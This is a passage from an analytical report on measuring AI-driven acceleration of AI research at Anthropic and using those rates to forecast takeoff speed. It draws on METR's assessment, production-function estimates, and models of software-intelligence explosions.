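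METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. In its review, METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. The summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

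### What eight times as much code implies

Code volume can be measured without relying on people's opinions of their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as in 2021–2024. Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, asked what can be inferred from this about output per researcher. He stresses that the answer is his own and that others at METR disagree with it.

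He starts with a standard production function from economics, called Cobb–Douglas:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at 0.5. If the amount of code rises by a factor of *M* and other work stays the same, research output per person rises by a factor of *M*^β. Eight times the code therefore gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research per person.

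This assumes a particular degree to which code can partly replace other work, such as thinking and reading results. Economists call that degree the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case. If σ is lower, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, and if it is higher, code can replace the other work. Kwa tried a range of values, assuming each time that researchers divide their day to get the most research done.

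| Elasticity σ | Speed-up in coding needed to explain the eightfold rise | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people will write eight times as much only if coding has become enormously faster, which also frees much of their time for other work. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because people will spend most of their day coding. The two effects happen to nearly cancel when *M* is near *e*² ≈ 7.4. If all research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, so the eightfold rise rules that case out.

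AI probably helps more with routine code than with code where mistakes are costly. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

The eightfold rise is the weak point, because AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Taking 1.83 as the middle value, Anthropic's real increase would be 8 ÷ 1.83 = 4.4 times, and output per researcher would fall to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise than that. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and 5.8 times the old level a quarter later. A switch from human to AI style can't account for most of the increase in that quarter.

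Researchers may also be using AI to produce code they would never have spent their own time writing. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's whole statistical method for one check. A reader of Kwa's essay described something similar in product work, where teams could test ideas more easily but found good ones about as often as before.

This second objection is harder to answer, because the calculation treats people's choices as evidence of what is valuable. Developers who misjudged their own speed by some 40 percentage points in 2025 might also misjudge how much of their day to spend with a coding agent, particularly if they enjoy using one. However, Kwa also assumed that AI helped only with code, which could make the estimate too low. A gain of 1.3 times on the other half of the job would raise the 2.8 figure to 3.2. His central estimate of about 2.5 times seems reasonable for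 mid-2026, though there is a real chance that the true figure was below 2.

In Greenblatt's model, 2.5 times the labour makes research 2.5^0.55 = 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research with no extra compute would take about 3.5 times the labour. Kwa's result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the effect of AI on its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

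### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Trials, surveys and code counts don't measure the last row of the table, so the forecaster has to calculate it. METR tried to measure it directly in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict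 reviewed their work.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, which is the smaller part of the total uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate could fall between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how METR assumed task difficulty was distributed, and that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Adding more models won't solve this problem, because it comes from how the scale of ability is spaced.

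When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own record is more reliable. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster by comparison.

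With public models alone, as Mowshowitz notes, a sceptic could see a single step at Claude Mythos Preview and no change of slope after it. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and strengthened the case for a lasting change rather than a one-off step. Including them also helps to explain why the public ECI could keep rising steadily while METR saw acceleration inside the company.

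METR's overall estimate of about twice the earlier rate covers only well-specified tasks and draws partly on evidence METR couldn't publish. Most of the team accepted the estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the research process, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had seen the redacted evidence, thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

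The public has one contested benchmark calculation and the judgement of a team that saw more evidence. That judgement deserves some weight, since METR had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. The result was also higher than some well-informed outsiders had predicted. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But for calculating takeoff speed, 1.9 is a central guess, and 1.4 is also plausible.

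### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Progress at an AI company can speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. Reasoning models, which people invented, probably explain much of the earlier acceleration in Epoch AI's ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but thought other factors unrelated to AI assistance had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these factors. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though there was no consensus among Anthropic's staff.

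An acceleration to 1.9 times the old rate means that 0.9 has been added to a rate of 1. If AI supplied 80% of the addition, then

pace with AI's contribution alone = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, and other causes alone to 1.18 times. The research speed-up is the pace with AI divided by the pace without it, or 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.6. The old pace already includes a little help from AI in 2024 and 2025, which makes this estimate slightly too low. Using the 80% figure pushes the estimate up, because it describes October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average over a whole year that includes months when AI's share was smaller. Both inputs are too uncertain for the difference between 1.6 and 1.7 to matter.

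Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, the company does best to give them *K* times as much compute to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, software progress then rises by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*, and labour contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's figure of 80% by 0.55 reduces AI's share to 44%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is a separate budget.

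| Measured acceleration | AI's part at 80% | AI's part at 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| 2.9 times | 2.52 | 1.84 |

The argument depends on compute being available at a steady price. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the essay, reports that Tadepalli concedes this is probably false, since extra chips for research have to come from the market or be diverted from serving customers. By his numbers, though, the price would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling before AI got the full 80%.

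Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic moved chips into research only because AI had made its researchers productive enough to justify them, the acceleration wouldn't have happened without AI, and METR's larger share is the right one for the question METR asked. Tadepalli's split instead addresses what would happen if the chips ran out or a law capped them. The labour gain would remain, but the rest of the acceleration would disappear.

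His point also helps to reconcile estimates that otherwise look far apart. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Since training compute isn't accelerating, software progress would have to be perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and research compute matter equally, the labour gain has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra ends up at around ten times, which she notes is close to the staff's own figure of 12.

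Kwa's 2.5 times looks far too small beside that, but it could be right under some assumptions. If AI raised overall progress to 1.72 times its old pace, and software supplies half the progress, software progress would be 1 + 0.72 ÷ 0.5 = 2.4 times as fast. With no extra research compute, the labour gain would have to be 2.4², or about 6. If Anthropic had also raised research compute to 2.4 times its earlier trend, a labour gain of 2.4 would be enough, which is close to what Kwa inferred from the code. If the 1.4 figure is the right one instead, AI's part would be 1.32, software progress would be 1.64 times as fast, and the labour gain would be 1.64² = 2.7 even without extra compute.

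That match means a forecaster can accept METR's result without believing that Anthropic's researchers had become ten times as productive, but it doesn't prove anything, since every exponent in it is a guess. Figures for the growth in Anthropic's research compute would help decide between these accounts, but the company hasn't published them.

### Thresholds set in advance

A company that waits until acceleration is obvious may have little time left to decide how to respond. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to its models' capabilities, therefore sets a threshold in advance. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research,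 and the cause must plausibly be AI automating the research rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's August Risk Report said AI had made the company's research considerably faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa recounts. METR also read a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

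METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Reasonable choices of method move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold in August depended as much on how the threshold was worded as on the facts.

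In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

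Both positions are defensible. METR compared the past year with an average rate, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher. A contribution of 1.7 falls short if AI has to supply the whole doubling, but METR's central estimate roughly meets the threshold if overall progress has to double and AI only has to be the plausible main cause.

In its November announcement, Anthropic said it expects a doubling. This is useful evidence about the coming year because the company has inside information. But unlike Cotra's reading, it doesn't depend on what has already happened, so it isn't a new measurement of the research speed-up.

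The option to act on expected progress is still the best part of the policy, because an observed doubling takes months to confirm. If the rate of progress has doubled, six months of waiting allows as much progress as a year did at the old rate.

### What AI companies could publish

Most of the disputes above continue because a few numbers are missing. Chan and colleagues want companies to report both growth in algorithmic efficiency and AI's share of research contributions. Efficiency growth would be more useful for gauging takeoff speed because it measures the pace of research directly, but it is among the information Anthropic redacted.

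AI developers that report how fast their software is improving should also report growth in their research compute and number of researchers. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether software is improving faster because AI has made researchers more productive or because the developer has added chips or hired more people.

Data on how researchers spend their time would be informative and easy to collect. In Kwa's model, Anthropic's staff now spend 17% of their time coding if code is a poor substitute for other work, and 83% if it is a good one. A company could find out which figure is closer by asking its staff to keep a time diary for a week. Code counts would be meaningful only if the company also checked how many more lines AI uses than people did for the same job, and how much of the new code is still in use a few months later.

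METR advised Anthropic to survey more staff, offer finer answer options and change the framing. It also urged Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Repeating the fixed-task trial with each new model would add a measurement that doesn't depend on how productive people feel.

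For capability itself, the most useful addition would be the date each model became available to most of the company's employees. METR used these dates to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. With the dates, outsiders could calculate progress without the distortion from release delays and see when a model could start helping to build its successor.

Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is fair, but it applies much more to the company's methods than to the size of its gains. A company could set each quantity to 100 in some past quarter and publish only the changes since then. Readers would learn that algorithmic efficiency was growing twice as fast as before, or that research compute had tripled, without learning the methods or the budget. The company could do the same for the split of compute between safety and capabilities. METR had planned to check that split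 at Anthropic, but the company dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

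## Calculating takeoff speed from the measured rates

A forecaster can describe takeoff by how much AI still has to improve (the distance), how fast it is improving (the speed), and how much that speed may rise as better AI helps to build better AI (the acceleration). *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates all three.

### Distance divided by speed

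Davidson's distance is the increase in effective compute needed to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half went to labour, so AI at the 20% threshold could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but AI might pass a 5% threshold with a single success such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

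Davidson had only weak evidence about the size of the gap. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, for a total increase of 300 × 300 = 90,000 times, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain sizes suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, so Davidson, "extrapolating heroically", estimated that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute, which is two orders of magnitude. He settled on four orders of magnitude and thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

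He measured speed as the growth of effective compute, which is the product of software quality, computing power per dollar and spending on the largest training run. He expected companies to triple the largest run's share of the world's AI chips each year until the share could no longer grow that fast. After that, effective compute would grow by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Over the whole crossing, growth averages about 0.5, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

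This calculation leaves out AI's own contribution. In Davidson's full model, AI gradually takes over tasks in AI research, chip design and the wider economy, which speeds up software and hardware progress and makes more money available for training. If AI automates a fraction *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research output rises by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − *x*). Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks would raise output by at most the cube of that factor. Automating half of the tasks would therefore multiply output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters would multiply it by 4 to 64.

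A crude calculation shows how much this feedback could shorten the crossing. If *x* rises evenly from 0.2 to 1 across the gap, and AI makes progress at each point 1 ÷ (1 − *x*) times as fast, then each step takes 1 − *x* of the time it would take without AI. The average of 1 − *x* over that range is 0.4, so the crossing is 2.5 times as fast. Davidson's much more detailed simulations also gave a factor of about 2.5.

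| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, no AI automation | 8 years |
| Full model, no AI automation | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

The takeoff time in the second row is longer than in the first because the full model includes bottlenecks that the simple sum ignores. The median in the last row is shorter than the best-guess result partly because Davidson discarded simulations in which AI had automated more work by 2023 than it actually had. That removed many of the widest gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The median is also shorter because AI research was easier to automate than other work in some simulations.

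The simulated takeoffs took a median of three years, with a tenth taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5. After allowing for things the model omits, Davidson kept the median at three years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20.

The result depends most on how much compute it would take to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering that to about 10³¹ cuts the median takeoff to 1.7 years, because a lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap and lets companies cover more of the gap by putting a larger share of existing chips into one training run. The model includes no delay between building an AI system and using it, and it doesn't treat data as a separate input.

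### With the rates measured since

Davidson's growth rates turned out to be too low. He expected software efficiency to double about every two years, but most later estimates show it growing severalfold each year. According to the AI Futures Project's forecast, *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating his inputs moves the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

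Without feedback, the calculation needs only one line:

years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ (log₁₀ compute growth + log₁₀ software progress)

Take a gap of four orders of magnitude and training compute that grows 5 times a year:

| Software progress per year | Effective compute gained per year | Time to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 orders of magnitude | 4.0 years |
| 3 times | 1.2 | 3.4 years |
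| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.4 years |
| 50 times | 2.4 | 1.7 years |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 25 in software progress but only 2.4 in duration, because compute growth adds 0.7 orders of magnitude a year in every row. The size of the gap matters more. If software progress is threefold a year, a gap of one order of magnitude takes ten months to cross and a gap of eight takes almost seven years. Measuring software progress more accurately wouldn't narrow that range, and Davidson points out that the share of cognitive tasks AI can do will be hard to measure even during takeoff.

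The table also assumes that compute keeps growing fivefold a year, which it can't do for long unless chip production speeds up. If training compute grew only as fast as the supply of new chips, 2.5 times a year, the crossing would take 4.6 years with threefold annual software progress and 2.9 years with tenfold. If training runs stopped growing, the crossing would take 14 to 20 years with software progress of 1.6 to 1.9 times a year, the rate for pre-training at fixed compute. Gains from post-training would shorten that by an unknown amount.

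If AI doubles the pace of software progress, a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold, and the crossing takes 2.4 years instead of 3.4. This calculation assumes a constant speed-up, which AI that improves itself may not provide. Each gain could bring the next one sooner, or the next one could be so much harder that it takes longer despite the better AI.

### When each doubling speeds up the next

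The returns to software research (*r*) are the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers.

If *r* is 1.3, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.3) = 1.7 for each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling therefore takes 1.7 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 1.7 ÷ 2 = 0.85 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work, and even with twice the researchers it takes 1.35 times as long. In general,

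time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

This version assumes that nothing is lost when more researchers work at once. With a first doubling of three months, it gives:

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Date of runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30 months | never |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 23 months | 49 months |
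| 1.3 | 0.85 | 16 months | 20 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 10 months | 10 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At *r* = 1.3, each doubling takes about 0.85 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 3 months, an endless series of doublings would take 3 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about 20 months, so efficiency would become infinite by then unless something limited it.

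The length of the first doubling can matter more to takeoff speed than whether *r* is above 1. Forecasters focus on that threshold because it decides whether software progress can keep accelerating by itself, but over the first thousandfold gain, an *r* of 1.1 is only seven months faster than an *r* of 1. A first doubling of one month divides every time in the table by three. Davidson expected software to double within a month once AI could do all cognitive work, and this was his main reason for expecting less than a year between that point and superintelligence.

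Full automation is a strong assumption. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If that work counts as automated, Davidson's rule implies that research output is multiplied by 1.35 to 2.5. That is a useful speed-up, but most of the research workforce still doesn't double when software efficiency doubles.

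Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the log growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year and research staff grow 2.36-fold, *r* is ln 3 ÷ ln 2.36 = 1.28. With the same staff growth, the other estimates of software progress, 2-fold and 10-fold a year, give 0.8 and 2.7. So whether there is an explosion can depend on which estimate of software progress is right, even though the choice hardly affected the simple sum.

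*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates, which mostly fall in that range. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 in their 2025 Forethought paper on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used 1.2, from computer vision. A study of computer chess found 0.83. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 (interval 1.07 to 3.21) for language models.

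All of these estimates could be too high, because compute was growing quickly in the years they cover and may account for some of the gains. They could also be too low, since most leave out post-training. Research effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how soon progress would become ten times as fast as it is today. Starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months, they got about 17 months. Their calculation uses two numbers, λ and β, where the formula above has one. λ describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Returns are λ ÷ β, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last.

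They used a λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, and hard to reconcile with their own warning that researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With *r* unchanged, progress reaches the tenfold pace after 23 months if λ is 1, and after 44 months if λ is 0.5. Forecasters who agree on *r* can therefore disagree by a factor of two or more about how long an explosion would take.

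### Each cycle takes time

In the formula, every improvement speeds up research instantly, but real feedback loops have a delay. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop its generation time. It can be long for AI because developers usually have to train a new model before it can help with research, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more.

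Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time, the length of one improvement cycle, shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit before that date. If the generation time is fixed, growth stays finite however large the improvement per cycle. For example, software that starts with a score of 2 and squares it every three months reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 by the end of a year. Its doubling time falls from three months to about eleven days, but its score stays finite because only four cycles fit into a year.

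This kind of growth is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite at a finite date. It can't occur in the models that economists usually adapt for AI, but it becomes the normal result of strong feedback once Ord adds a delay.

Ord's proof doesn't rule out a dangerous takeoff, since a gain of more than 30,000 times in a year would still be fast. It does show that the formula must stop working at the 20-month date in the table. At *r* = 1.3, the eighth doubling would take less than a month, which is possible only if developers have found a way to use improvements without a long training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving the same model through post-training, or make training faster, but nobody knows the limits of either approach.

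Ord also objects that these models usually measure how cheaply AI can do a researcher's work and then let efficiency grow. This describes a rapidly growing workforce of equally able researchers, which he calls a labour explosion. AI could also become more intelligent, so he regards such models as a lower bound.

### Two kinds of return

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, addresses part of that complaint. The usual model treats research ability as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible, for example, that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

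He therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Each has its own return, defined in the same way as *r*, and a software intelligence explosion requires both returns to be greater than 1.

Greater efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks AI can't do limit output. AI must also become able to do more of them. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, AI that can do half of all research tasks raises output at most sixfold, even if it does them instantly and for free. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

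Capability alone also fails, because it doesn't increase the number of AI workers. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 1,000. Making the AI more versatile lets the company spread that work over more tasks, but total output cannot exceed the work of 2,000 people. To run more AI workers on the same chips, the company needs more efficient AI.

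| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The efficiency returns of 1.07 come from dividing the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency (2.5-fold) by the logarithm of the growth in research staff (2.36-fold). Tadepalli pooled four widely varying estimates to get the efficiency gain. The one he trusts most is 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling cost of getting a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of better hardware. The lowest, 9% a year, counts only algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale. Leaving it out would raise efficiency returns to about 1.26.

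To estimate capability returns, he used METR's time horizons. He attributed 46% of their growth to software and assumed that a model can do every research task up to the length of its horizon. If research work is divided between short and long tasks as it is in METR's suite, where longer tasks account for fewer hours of work, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the remaining human work.

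The capability figure is based on little data, even though it looks comfortably high. Only 15 tasks have measured human times longer than four hours, and they determine the 60%. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four would cut capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. The median in Tadepalli's simulations is 2.01, also lower than his central estimate, because his preferred values are towards the favourable end of the ranges he tested.

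Returns to efficiency alone were too low for an explosion in 37% of the simulations, returns to capability alone in 7%, and both in another 7%. The remaining 49% produced an explosion, but Tadepalli stresses that this share is not the probability of one, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

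The most useful thing to measure is how fast efficiency is improving. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The relevant measure is the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance. Companies know this for their own frontier models, but outsiders have to guess it from prices.

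Passing the test wouldn't by itself make takeoff fast, because Tadepalli's conditions concern whether growth eventually accelerates and give no duration. With a return of 1.07 and a first doubling of three months, the simple formula gives a thousandfold gain in 25 months, compared with 30 months without acceleration. If the return barely exceeds 1, takeoff would be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth for two years.

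### Can experiments keep up?

Tadepalli's model includes the compute for running AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, which many people think is the more serious limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or word fragments, a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than these models, OpenAI could have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though this figure could be ten times too high or too low. They would all have to share the same limited supply of chips for their experiments.

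Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so with experiment compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research output by 2^0.55 = 1.46 instead of 2. The ratio of successive doubling times becomes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55). At *r* = 1.3, each doubling takes 1.16 times as long as the last, so progress no longer accelerates. Acceleration requires *r* to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of *r* is just above that threshold for language models and below it for computer vision.

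Tadepalli's own data are a reason for similar caution. When he counts experiment compute as part of research effort, the logarithm of effort grows by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and his estimate of efficiency returns falls from 1.07 to 0.80. He puts this estimate at the edge of his range, but it should be the central case for a reader who thinks experiments are essential.

The weights in Greenblatt's formula are guesses. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute by estimating the elasticity of substitution between them, and got two opposite answers. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so plenty of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they counted only experiments at the scale of frontier models, it was roughly zero, so research would need labour and compute in fixed proportions, which would prevent an explosion.

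The objection depends mainly on whether researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale. If small experiments remain informative, better software lets researchers run more of them on the same chips, because each one needs less compute. But if companies use better software to train effectively larger models, and experiments have to grow in proportion, each experiment uses as much compute as before and the number of experiments stays the same.

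Researchers already predict the performance of large models from small ones, and Chan and colleagues think AI could get better at making these predictions. AI could also work on ideas that need fewer experiments, or none. But researchers relying on small tests could easily have undervalued the transformer, because its advantage grew with scale. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, and companies could help by publishing how often the results of small experiments hold up in large training runs.

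A shortage of data could also slow progress, as well as a shortage of compute. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage in mathematics and coding. It also suits part of AI research, since an AI agent can change a training method and test whether the result improves. In fields such as biology, feedback comes from slower and more expensive experiments.

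### Research taste and the starting date

Choosing experiments better is another way to get around a shortage of them. AI Futures Project builds its model around this skill, which it calls research taste. In the model, takeoff starts with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. AI then matches the company's best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally becomes superintelligent. The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over a typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

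In the model's median case, after full automation, taste improves more slowly than ideas get harder to find. If better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. In the group's earlier model, made for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Only 17% of the new simulations had doublings that shortened by at least that much.

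The change came mainly from a new estimate of how quickly taste improves, which the group based on how fast AI had crossed the human range on other measures. That is a reasonable stand-in, but crossing times vary greatly between skills, as the record in mathematics shows.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that going from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. His results from the model were 26% and 43%. He used his own judgement to raise the second figure by 17 percentage points, mainly because AI might also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

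The starting date is also uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the arrival of the automated coder can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. METR's researcher suspected that time horizons were too poorly defined to estimate that parameter and preferred direct estimates of how much AI speeds people up. The starting date matters for takeoff speed too, because an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff in the AI Futures Project's simulations.

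The group has since adopted that approach. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group's forecasts with Lifland, put uplift at 2 in mid-2026. He assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The resulting date is spring 2028, close to his median from earlier in the year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he had moved that median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

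This is easier to check than a time horizon of months, but its starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound on current uplift. From there, the excess over 1 would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which is almost nine doublings and would take 44 months. His higher figure draws partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and people have badly misjudged their own speed-ups before.

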